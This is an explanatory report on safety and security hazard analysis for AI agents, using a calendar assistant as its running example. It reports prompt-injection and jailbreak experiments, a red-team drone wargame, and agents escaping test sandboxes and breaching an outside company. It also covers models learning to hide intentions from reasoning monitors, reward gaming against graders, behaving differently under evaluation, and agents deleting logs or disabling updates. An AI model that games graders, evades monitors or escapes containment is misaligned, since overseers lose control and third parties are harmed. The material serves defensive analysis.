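Ranking by severity alone treats accidents and attacks equally, which is reasonable because the medical email harms the user equally either way. It also suits STPA, which is a worst-case method, but it leaves many ties. For example, the calendar analysis lists nine causes of E1, in which the agent emails private details to someone who is not attending the event. Four are accidental, four are deliberate and one is a case of overstepping, but all nine lead to the same loss.

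Berger describes a priority number that separates such ties. Analysts give each unsafe control action a rating from 1 to 5 for severity (SV), for how little time there is to respond (ATR), and for how poorly they understand it (SOK, for "strength of knowledge"). They multiply the three ratings and drop the actions with low scores before looking for causes. Each remaining scenario then gets ratings for its likelihood (LH) and for how poorly the analysts understand the scenario itself:

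- Priority of an action = SV × ATR × SOK of the action
- Priority of a scenario = priority of the action × LH × SOK of the scenario

The ratings below are invented.

| Scenario | SV | ATR | SOK, action | LH | SOK, scenario | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standing instructions require a reason, so the agent mentions the medical appointment | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 240 |
| A stranger's invitation tells the agent to explain every change | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 320 |
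| The agent stops after emailing half the attendees | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 24 |

Ignorance about a scenario usefully raises its score, so the scenario does not drop down the list just because nobody has studied it. The likelihood rating is the weak point for attacks. If someone publishes an invitation that works against the agent's model, analysts might raise the likelihood of the second scenario from 2 to 5. Its priority would then rise from 320 to 800, even though nobody had changed the agent.

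Multiplication can also rank trivial scenarios above severe ones. A trivial, frequent and poorly understood scenario can score 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, while a well-understood scenario with the worst possible severity and no time to respond, but a low likelihood, scores 5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 25. These ratings are only ranks, so a 4 for severity does not mean twice as much harm as a 2. Hospitals use a similar number that multiplies severity, occurrence and detectability. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, which covers lung radiotherapy at a British centre, calls the use of this number a recognised problem. Published studies have acted on anything from the top 5% of entries to all of them. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, many studies say the ranking is mainly for qualitative comparison.

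Priority numbers may not save work either, because in Berger's experience teams spend less effort writing scenarios but more estimating ratings. The numbers do help when the results have to influence a design. She also wants system experts closely involved whenever a team drops an unsafe control action. Their involvement matters even more in a joint analysis, because the team drops the action before anyone has asked how an attacker might use it.

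Analysts can rank the defences by coverage, meaning the number of scenarios each one works against, instead of ranking the scenarios. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame in which the defenders gave priority to measures that work across several scenarios. The next table applies this ranking to the nine causes of E1, using the defences already discussed for the calendar agent. The counts are untested judgements about how each measure works.

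| Measure | Causes it stops, out of nine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template for routine notices | 8 | An altered mail tool can still copy the other emails that the user approves |
| Rule based on the guest list, which the agent may not edit | 6 | A guest list that someone has altered, a group address that expands after the check, and an altered mail tool |
| Clearer standing instructions | 1 | Everything except the instruction to give a reason |
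| Detector for planted instructions | 1 | Everything except a stranger's invitation with a known pattern |

Analysts can make a coverage count without estimating how likely an attack is. The count also shows the value of a joint analysis, since a security team working alone would count only the four deliberate causes. Its main flaw is that it depends on how finely the analysts divide the scenarios. If they listed 20 wordings of the stranger's invitation separately, the detector would go from covering 1 cause in 9 to as many as 20 in 28 without having improved.

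A sensible compromise is to rank losses by severity and choose measures by coverage. Likelihood ratings can then help rank the accidental causes that remain. A deliberate cause with a severe outcome should stay on the list even if nobody has tried it yet.

### A wargame between two teams

In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute presented a wargame that is a rare test of STPA-Sec on a system with an agent. In the exercise, one operator supervises a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a military base. The operator tells an agent what they want, and the agent sends commands through a tool server to the drones' flight controls. A vision model reports what the cameras detect.

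The blue team defended the system and the red team attacked it, and both used STPA-Sec. Blue analysed its own design in the usual way. Red had only an outsider's knowledge, so it worked out what any system of this kind must do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and recognise things worth reporting. It identified five responsibilities, all of which were in blue's design. Red then looked for unsafe control actions and for attacks that could cause them, preferring attacks that would work on different versions of the system.

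| Result | Number of attacks, out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to blue's system | 20 | 95% |
| Not anticipated by blue | 11 | 52% |
| Fully successful | 3 | 14% |
| Partly successful | 7 | 33% |
| Unsuccessful | 11 | 52% |

Ten attacks, or 48%, therefore succeeded at least in part. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 attacks, so at least one of those failed. Walsh and colleagues do not report how many of the unanticipated attacks succeeded, although that number would indicate how well blue's measures worked against them.

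In one successful attack, red used ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real intruder. Nothing malfunctioned, because the designers wanted the drone to investigate such signals, and blue had no measure against the attack. The rival's ordinary invitation to the calendar agent works similarly. Intruders disguised as friendly forces failed because blue had a separate system for identifying its own people. The exercise could not establish whether visual patterns meant to confuse the vision model would work, so practical testing was recommended.

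Red's list also took timing into account, with one idea to attack when the sensors were already degraded and another involving bad weather. Only two attacks on the list are plainly aimed at the language model. The rest mostly target sensors, radio links, batteries, the vision model or the human operator's attention. This supports Walsh and colleagues' claim that STPA-Sec steers red teams towards the whole system. Earlier research at their institute had criticised tests of generative AI for concentrating on the model.

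But the wargame did not measure what STPA-Sec adds, because no team worked without it. Blue anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks, and a team using a threat checklist or its own experience might have anticipated 5 or 15. Since both teams used versions of the same method, they may have missed the same attacks, which the count would leave out. The exercise tested only deliberate causes, so it does not show how well blue would have predicted accidents.

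### The NVIDIA and Lakera experiments

Ghosh and colleagues ran attacks against working software, NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, whereas a wargame tests whether analysts can anticipate attacks. The assistant searches a user's documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. It follows these steps in a fixed order, and its tools are read-only, so it cannot send an email or alter a record.

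The researchers inserted hostile text directly into the user's request or the search results and measured its effect at three later steps. Inserting it directly avoids a common problem with such tests, where a planted document has no effect and the testers may not know whether the model resisted the text or the search never found it. However, the results cover only cases where the text has already got in, so they do not give an outsider's overall chance of success.

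The security experiment had 22 scenarios, with 21 attacks per scenario and 5 runs per attack, for a total of 2,310 runs. Scores ranged from 0, for no effect, to 1, for full success. Between the first summary and the final report, the average score rose from 0.42 to 0.44 when the hostile text came from the user, but fell from 0.38 to 0.17 when it came from search results. The paper says that the two later steps reduced the risk from search results by 68% and 65%, but those reductions would leave a score of about 0.04. The figures fit if 68% and 65% are the shares that remained after each step, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.

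The average scores don't show how often an attacker could succeed by persisting. The researchers ran each scenario 105 times, and 19 of the 22 scenarios succeeded fully at least once, including some with a very low average. They then took a few scenarios in which search results made the assistant include unrelated links or phrases, and added an instruction to the final step forbidding this. The average score fell by about half, but each of these scenarios still succeeded at least once, so an office worried about a single leak would have little reason to feel safer.

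The content-safety experiment used 2,200 attacks, 200 in each of 11 categories, that disguised requests for harmful material as scientific questions. Without added defences, 24.0% of the attacks succeeded. Adding rules to the prompts and a small model to screen the final step reduced the rate to 3.7%. Personal information and unauthorised advice were among the categories that still needed more protection.

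If each attempt had a 3.7% chance of success, a user who made 20 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because 3.7% is an average over many different requests, whose individual success rates may range from 0% to 100%.

Other models judged whether the attacks had succeeded, which adds some uncertainty. In the security experiment, the judge gave the same score as a person in 76.8% of 99 sampled reports, and was within half a point in 98%. Its average score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the human scores. In the content-safety experiment, the three candidate judges agreed with one another 66% of the time. The choice of judge also changed the measured success rate without defences, which was 21% with the screening model instead of 24%. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall to 3.7%.

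Ghosh and colleagues published 10,796 recorded runs, which they divided into a security part and a safety part.

| Recorded runs | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Without defences | 2,596 | 2,200 |
| With defences | 2,600 | 2,200 |
| Additional attacks | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless requests | 200 | 200 |

Although the paper defines safety broadly enough to include security, the researchers ran and stored the safety and security experiments separately. They also measured them differently, so the halved average score cannot be compared with the fall from 24.0% to 3.7%. The harmful requests in the safety experiment were deliberate, so it did not look for accidents. The researchers write that their security experiment focused on misuse and did not study failures caused by ambiguous goals or unfamiliar conditions. Only the 400 harmless requests resemble ordinary use.

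Inserting text partway through an agent's work would suit a joint test well. For the calendar agent, testers could replace the output of `list_events` with a private appointment in one run and a planted instruction in another. In both runs, they would measure whether private details reached Bob. A third run could contain nothing deceptive but make the meeting hard to move, to see whether the agent oversteps. The team would then have the same measure of harm for all three kinds of cause.

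### Comparisons with other methods

The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. Like Leveson's similar claim, this comes from the method's own developers, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

The most careful one is a controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), described in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups and had each group analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method for each system, so that every method was used once on every system.

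| Average result | STPA | Failure-mode table | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported safety requirements | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of the types of requirement | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Minutes spent | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA did best on both measures of results but took longest. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The shares in the first row add up to 1, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. If so, the row measures how much each method produced, not what share of all the requirements it found. Per minute, STPA produced only about 10% more than the failure-mode table. But each session was limited to two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time.

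The second row conflicts with the handbook's claim. STPA found only 70% of the types of requirement that the three methods found together. Inexperienced students may well miss things that experts would not, and each method has only three results. Still, the experiment is a reason for analysts to use a failure-mode table alongside STPA if they have time. Another reason, from the radiotherapy review, is that the two methods look at different aspects of risk and can find different causes.

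McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA with three other systems methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. They scored each result against a benchmark analysis, counting hits and false alarms. STPA had the most hits and the second-fewest false alarms. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled.

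Case studies in other fields had broadly similar results, but they differ more on whether STPA is enough. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several of them. Two on autonomous ships found that STPA covered the most important hazards. One on mobile robots favoured STPA over bowtie diagrams, which show an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, but still recommended using both. A study of automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods it tried.

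*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers how developers build a machine-learning component and what happens inside it. DeepSTPA revealed hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. Some of this difference would probably appear with any larger diagram, because analysts have more commands to examine. This also applies to an agent when analysts draw the model and the program around it as two boxes.

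There is less evidence about STPA-Sec than about STPA. Wei and Madnick compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS and got a mixed result, which *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) links to the methods' different starting points. STPA-Sec works from the top down and includes the organisation around the technology, whereas CHASSIS involves following information flows and considering what a misuser might do.

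These comparisons counted hazards or requirements, or measured agreement with another analysis. None measured how many accidents or attacks a method prevented. A long list may contain many trivial entries, and the analysis used as a benchmark may be incomplete. The evidence supports choosing STPA for its breadth, but does not show how much safer it would make an agent.

### Why two analysts get different results

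An STPA analysis depends on many decisions that the method leaves to the analyst. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists some, including where to draw the boundary, what counts as a controller and how to group scenarios. According to the paper, different analysts are likely to produce different diagrams and hazards from the same sources. It also says that methods like STPA make these judgements open to inspection but do not remove the need for them.

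In a small example from the wargame, blue and red identified the same four losses but ranked them differently. Blue put loss of life first and sensitive information last, while red put sensitive information first, the failure of the base's defence second and loss of life third. They also found most of the same hazards, but blue missed the possibility that a drone might become uncontrollable. The two teams had opposite aims and different knowledge, so this is not a clean test of reliability, but it suggests that a defender's priorities are a poor guide to what an attacker will want.

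Early decisions affect the rest of the analysis. For example, an analyst who omits the company that runs the model from the calendar agent's diagram will probably never ask about the private data in that company's records.

Experience also influences which scenarios seem worth pursuing. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy system, an outside team carried out most of the STPA. The team chose scenarios that interested the hospital department, and that interest depended on recent experiences and apparent gaps in existing controls. According to the study, the resulting priorities are subjective and other departments cannot adopt them. A company that recently had a phishing attack would probably rank the calendar agent's scenarios differently from one that recently had a serious scheduling failure.

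Other methods also give varying results. According to the paper on lung radiotherapy, published analyses of radiosurgery list between 86 and 409 failure modes. Some of that range reflects differences in hospitals' equipment and scope rather than disagreement. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), which compares two methods at a clinic, notes that earlier work found low reliability in some methods.

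Combining several people's analyses improves the result. Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested a related systems method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, and found high validity when they pooled the participants' analyses. For example, if three analysts each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a scenario, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. People with the same training overlook the same things, so the real gain is smaller. Pairing a safety engineer with a security specialist should therefore help more than adding a second safety engineer. The two should write their first lists separately, then discuss the differences.

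### What a reviewer can check

Reviewers can check whether the analysts followed each path to its end and recorded their decisions. They have no single correct answer to compare an analysis with, because two sound analyses can differ.

The easiest check is traceability. Berger includes a table that starts from a finished scenario and works back to the loss. One for the calendar agent looks like this:

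| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 4 | Scenario: the standing instructions require a reason, so the model gives the medical appointment |
| 3 | Unsafe control action E1: the agent emails private details to someone who is not attending |
| 2 | Control action: `send_email` |
| 1 | Constraint: text that other people can read must not contain private details they have no right to see |
| 1 | Hazard H-1: such text does contain them |
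| 1 | Loss L-1: private information reaches someone with no right to it |

A break in the chain points to a mistake, such as the label on U2 that did not fit the original wording of H-1. Tracing from the losses down to the scenarios can also reveal gaps. The calendar analysis worked out the causes of only E1 and U1, which lead to L-1 and L-3, so it has no scenario for L-2, in which an attendee learns of a change too late, or for L-4, in which someone acts on a false message in the user's name. Each of those losses has a hazard and unsafe control actions, so the gap is easy to miss when tracing up from the scenarios. Berger found that spreadsheets and drawing software made such links hard to maintain, and suggests trying dedicated tools.

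Missing controllers are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not in the diagram. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looked for them in the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers and in related regulation. It found four control actions with no named person or body to carry them out. These were maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. Access controls and sandboxes had named controllers, but the documents named nobody to write the policies these enforced. They also named a controller who could expand a deployment but none who could reduce it. The paper acknowledges that the companies may have such people internally without saying so.

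The same questions expose gaps in the calendar agent's control structure. The operator grants permissions, but no command withdraws them. The privacy rule has no owner who would find out if it blocked legitimate emails all day. A reviewer can check each command by asking who gives it, who can reverse it, and what feedback they receive.

Unexamined causes are easier to count. The calendar agent has 12 unsafe control actions, and the prompts cover five parts of the control loop. With an accidental and a deliberate cause for each part, there are 12 × 5 × 2 = 120 cells, plus 12 possible entries for overstepping. The analysis filled 18 of these 132. Both of its tables of causes lack a row for the controlled process, although the prompts cover it. These gaps are fine in a demonstration, but a reviewer should not accept them before a release. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes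 a formal structure for scenarios partly so that reviewers can find such gaps.

Not every cell needs an entry, but the analysts should distinguish cells where they looked and found nothing from cells they did not examine. They should also list everything they dropped during ranking, with the reason, so that the team can restore an old scenario without starting again if a new attack makes it plausible. A reviewer might sample a few dropped items and ask a security specialist whether the reasons still hold against an attacker who can try 100 times.

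Even a well-organised table can omit an important danger, so it helps to test the analysis against events the analysts did not know about. The *STPA Handbook* mentions evaluations in which analysts were not told about a past accident, and in some of these only STPA found its cause. A reviewer can do a small version of this test by collecting a few real incidents with similar agents, including at least one accident, one attack and one case of overstepping. If the analysis does not cover one of them, the reviewer should find the step at which it was missed. An incident missing from the causes may need only a new entry, but if it matches none of the losses, the team must return to step 1.

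## Joint analysis before release

The worked analysis began with a calendar agent that somebody had already designed. In a real project, people make the decisions behind such a design over weeks or months, and it would be slow and expensive to call the safety and security specialists together for each one. A decision needs joint work if at least one of these statements is true:

- It opens or closes a way to a loss for both accidental and deliberate causes.
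- It adds a safeguard against one kind of cause that changes the risk from the other, for better or worse.

Overstepping counts as accidental here, because nobody is attacking the system.

The mail-reading tool discussed earlier meets the first condition, since both mistakes and attacks could start from an incoming email. Automatically resending every failed notice is a safeguard that means fewer attendees will miss a change, but someone who can fake failure reports could use it to make the agent send the same email hundreds of times. Replacing an outdated encryption library normally raises neither problem, so the security team can do it alone.

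With enough imagination, almost any decision passes this test. Even a date format could help an attacker, because colleagues in different countries read 3/4 as different days. A practical limit is to ask whether the other specialists would change anything if they knew about the decision. If not, a written note is enough. In doubtful cases it is usually better to meet, at least early in the project, because a needless meeting takes an hour, while removing a permission after launch may mean rebuilding the agent.

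| Stage | Input | Joint question | Output | Work that specialists can do apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The agent's purpose and the people it affects | Which powers should the agent have, and who can take each one away? | Losses, hazards, a first control structure, and a named person for each command | Research on past accidents; research on likely attackers |
| Model choice and training | Candidate models, training data and scoring rules | Does correcting one behaviour hide or worsen another? | Known weaknesses, and the conditions in which the model behaves acceptably | Accuracy measurements; checks for poisoned data |
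| Design and integration | The control structure and a list of tools and suppliers | What could each permission do after a mistake, and after a hostile input? | Enforceable rules, narrower permissions and a list of assumptions | Reliability of ordinary code; encryption and key storage |
| Testing | Causal scenarios and rules | Could the test itself cause a loss? | A result for each scenario, including "not tested" | Load tests; scans for known software flaws |
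| Release | The evidence from earlier stages | Do the safeguards still work when combined, and who accepts the remaining risk? | A signed decision with limits and conditions | Preparation of each specialist's evidence |

### Concept: who holds which power

At the concept stage, the team has only a description of who will do what, and no software to examine. Fleming developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) in a 2015 MIT thesis to check such descriptions. Analysts use it to look for incomplete control loops, unassigned safety responsibilities, and controllers that don't coordinate.

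*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STECA to AI developers that let coding agents work on the company's own software. These companies don't publish a concept document, so the researchers compiled one for a generic developer from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on individual models, and Californian and EU law. From this document they built a control structure with 21 rows, each listing a controller, its command, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. Where the sources gave no information, the researchers wrote "absent" rather than guess.

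The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published material was fairly detailed on monitoring and access controls, and most of the gaps there were about quantities. For example, a person may review a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that is fast enough. The material had much less detail on who is responsible for policies. Four control actions had nobody named to carry them out, and two of these are duties under California's law on frontier AI: assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and reporting incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

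The researchers' table includes an executive safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling, so the finding that someone may widen deployment but nobody may narrow it is too broad. However, the table does not name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use when confidence in it drops. This gap meets the test for joint work because the company would need the same authority after an accident and after an attack, and two separate teams could each assume that the other had it.

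Some of the gaps may have closed since the study. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The study's list of sources does not include this framework.

Concept work can also remove a danger so that nobody has to control it. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes an attempt to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state. Young also co-wrote the original proposal for STPA-Sec. Comer and Young started with the steps of the data centre's work and a generic design, and cut every step and feature that the work did not require. They then defined what each controller had to do, and repeated the process. This led to five design decisions made for security, but all five also affect accidents, as inferred in the last column.

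| Topic | Decision | Likely effect on accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The work tolerates delays and interruptions | Staff can shut equipment down after a fault without a crisis |
| Software and connections | Fixed software and no networking | No faulty update arrives over a network, but urgent repairs take longer |
| Design approach | Custom and special-purpose | Fewer unused functions can fail, but other sites offer less experience to learn from |
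| Movement of materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer wrong parts get in, and spare parts may arrive late |
| People on site | As few as possible | Fewer people can make mistakes or get hurt, and fewer can respond to a fire |

Comer and Young tell executives that agreeing on a strategy lets a company execute quickly, in "2 days vs 2 months". Their slides don't explain how they made this comparison, so it is only an indication. They also needed subject experts, and a facilitator because they had departed so far from standard STPA. A small company may not be able to arrange for these people.

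Their more useful conclusion for agents is that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefits. For example, an office could buy a general assistant that reads mail, browses the web and edits files, and then add filters to make it safe for scheduling. It could instead start with a program that can only see when people are busy and propose a time. That program can't explain or negotiate, but it never receives private details such as the title of a medical appointment.

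### Model choice and training: behaviour that nobody wrote down

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives scores called rewards, and gradually adopts the behaviour that earns the most. In symbols, training looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest value of

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Harm that doesn't affect the rewards has no influence on what the model learns.

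In an example with invented numbers, the calendar agent earns 1 point in training when Bob accepts a new time. He accepts 80% of the time without an explanation and 90% of the time if the agent mentions the medical appointment. An automated grader detects this leak in 1 case out of 10 and deducts c points. Leaking then earns 0.9 − 0.1c points on average and not leaking earns 0.8, so training favours leaking unless c is greater than 1. If the model finds wording that the grader detects only 2% of the time, c would have to exceed 5. Training against the grader could therefore produce the kind of leak that the grader is worst at catching, which is also the kind an attacker would want to cause.

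A learned policy is also hard to fit into STPA's control structure, because it has no separate parts with stated rules. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, keep STPA's losses and hazards but divide the task into phases instead of dividing the controller into parts, as an ordinary analysis would. They demonstrate this on a small drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone learns the whole mission as a single task over 20 million time steps, and the analysts then evaluate it separately on flying to a point, avoiding obstacles, and landing.

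They also change how analysts find causal scenarios. Nobody can read the reasons for an action in the network, so analysts disturb the drone and see when it behaves dangerously, for example by coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They add noise to its sensors, block up to half its field of view, delay its information by up to five frames, slow its motors' response, and vary the fog and wind. These tests show the conditions in which the drone can fly safely, such as a maximum wind speed, and what to change in training. If the drone lands badly in gusts, its developers might train it with more wind and deduct points for a hard touchdown. They then repeat the analysis, because the retrained drone may have new weaknesses.

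The disturbances in this study are accidental, but an attacker could cause some of them deliberately. Testing six settings for each of five disturbances gives 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. If the analysts weight each combination by how often it occurs, the share in which the drone fails is a reasonable guide to its performance in bad weather. But an attacker needs only the worst combination, so a joint analysis should report that too.

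Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantees and that people still have to interpret the results. It would also need changes for a language model. The phases carry over easily, since the calendar agent reads events, proposes a move, updates the calendar and notifies people. Testers can delay or shorten the list of events in steps, much as they can raise the wind speed. But there is no scale from 0 to 40 for how misleading an invitation is, so someone who knows how attackers write has to supply the hostile examples. An office that buys its model from another company can use the findings to limit what the agent does, but probably can't retrain the model.

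Safeguards in training can also weaken one another. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI aspires to turn this documentation into a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under containment, monitoring, and alignment training, which teaches the model to act as intended.

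OpenAI recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, and this guideline shows why the three belong in a joint analysis. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the graders also read it and deducted points for what they found, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. The training would appear to have worked, and the monitors would have lost their best evidence.

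Another guideline is to test the containment by having partly trained models try to break out of it. The model carrying out this security test may not be safe yet, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis before the test begins. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. They are OpenAI's own proposals, and there is no independent evidence so far that they work.

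### Design and integration: permissions, memory and suppliers

Once the team has a model, it decides what the model can access. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, written with security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, gives several examples of permissions that are dangerous with or without an attacker. In one, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart, which leaves the system easier to attack. In another, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it can write almost anywhere on the disk. A misunderstood request could have the same result, and narrower write access would prevent the deletion in either case.

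The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. This can reduce the number of routes information can take from a source to an action. An agent with four sources of text and three ways to send or change something has 4 × 3 = 12 routes. If the team splits it into one agent with two sources and one action, and another with two sources and two actions, 2 + 4 = 6 routes remain, as long as the agents exchange only fixed items such as times. If they can send each other free text, the other six routes become possible again.

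Human approval is a common safeguard against overstepping, but its design also affects attacks. The study of AI developers' frameworks also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts ask how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can add up to harm. The study describes how a reviewer who sees an agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it tends to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently, even if the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time. The researchers worked from public documents and did not observe reviewers, so they don't know how strong the effect is.

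An attacker who can influence the agent's actions can probably influence its explanations too. For the calendar agent, the program should therefore build the approval question from the actual tool call. Any explanation from the model can come afterwards, labelled as the model's. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

A safeguard also has to act in time. In the generic developer's system, automated monitors examine a coding session after it has finished, so their warning may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. Both specialists need to know this, because each might otherwise count the monitors as a barrier when they only help to repair the damage afterwards.

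Mistakes and attacks persist in an agent's memory in the same way. The agent might wrongly store "Dana's meetings can always move", or a stranger might plant that sentence in an invitation. An expiry date on stored notes would eventually remove it in either case. But deleting notes also removes evidence that investigators may need, so the program should record each change to the memory in a log that the agent can't edit.

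The agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A malicious supplier could exploit this, but an honest supplier's enthusiastic marketing could lead to the same bad choice. The agencies recommend describing tools in a standard format without persuasive language, which works regardless of the supplier's motives. They also recommend keeping a register of approved components and versions. In one of their examples, a scheduling component received broad access when the system started, and the agent kept relying on that approval. When an attacker took over the component, it could reach account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request.

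### Testing: hazards of the test itself

Testing an agent means letting it act, so a test can cause the harm it is meant to find. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training.

Such cases make it necessary to know how quickly someone can stop a test. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July activity with its newer monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company built the system after it knew what had happened. The September case is a better trial because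 the monitors were running live. They raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

Even in 18 minutes, an agent that makes one tool call every 10 seconds would make 108 calls before anyone looked. The OpenAI guidelines therefore include an automatic pause as well as an alert to the person on duty. The study of developers' frameworks used STPA and found a similar unsafe control action, a shutdown command that comes too late because the signal was delayed or the company's procedure for deciding was slow.

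Analysts can put the test through the same four steps as the agent. The loss is harm to someone who never agreed to take part, and the hazard is that the agent under test can affect real people or systems. The calendar agent offers several ways for this to happen:

- The testers copy a real calendar, so the test emails contain real appointments and go to real colleagues.
- Someone turns off the mail filter to measure the agent without it, and forgets to turn it on again.
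- A hostile invitation written for the test stays in the calendar, where the working version of the agent later reads it.
- An outsider gets hold of the testers' collection of successful attacks.
- The agent finds that it can score better by using an account outside the test.

The dangers of the test include accidents, an attack and a case of overstepping, so planning it involves both safety and security, even when the test concerns only security. Using invented people, addresses that can't receive mail and a separate calendar would remove most of the danger in this case.

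Isolation can make test results less reliable, however. The Australian guidance warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and an office full of invented people may be easy to recognise as a test. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking how often models recognise a test, with thresholds that block further progress. The Australian guidance suggests varying the conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. A team can make the simulated office more convincing by having the mail service return normal errors and delays. It shouldn't connect the agent to strangers' systems to add realism, because those strangers would then bear the risk of the experiment.

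OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stricter measures for the company's own research. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and continuously has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It also concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. An office testing a scheduling assistant does not need all of these measures, but it does need someone watching the test who can stop it.

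### Release: what the decision needs

At release, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An agent's context includes its tools and users, so evidence about a calendar agent with three tools and one user doesn't support releasing it with a fourth tool or to the whole office.

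A short case for the calendar agent could contain these claims, assuming its designers adopted the template and approval rule discussed earlier.

| Claim | Evidence | What would end the claim's validity |
|---|---|---|
| Routine notices reveal no private details | The program writes them from a template; tests cover a private appointment, a planted instruction and a meeting that is hard to move | Someone adds a free-text field to the template |
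| No meeting moves without the user's approval | The program refuses `update_event` until the user has approved the move; tests include a rival's urgent invitation | The operator exempts some meetings |
| The operator can withdraw the agent quickly | A timed rehearsal in which the operator cancels its access and completes any pending notices | The agent gets another account |
| The owner accepts the remaining risk | A signed list of known weaknesses and untested scenarios, including an altered mail tool | An incident or a newly published attack matches an item on the list |

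At this stage, the safety and security specialists look together for assumptions that one relies on and the other's evidence contradicts. For example, the safety specialist may assume that the mail filter is running, while the security specialist allows for an intruder who disables it. The person who approves the release needs a single list of assumptions with the evidence for each. Without it, they will probably miss such a conflict when both reports are favourable.

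Developers can release a model in stages. OpenAI divides release into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when a model's alignment is less certain, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as access widens. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

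The Australian guidance similarly recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases that can be reversed. The calendar agent could start by only proposing moves. After a few weeks without serious problems, it could carry out approved moves, and later it could send template notices. Each phase needs its own decision, and the organisation should name one person who can widen the agent's access and another who can narrow it.

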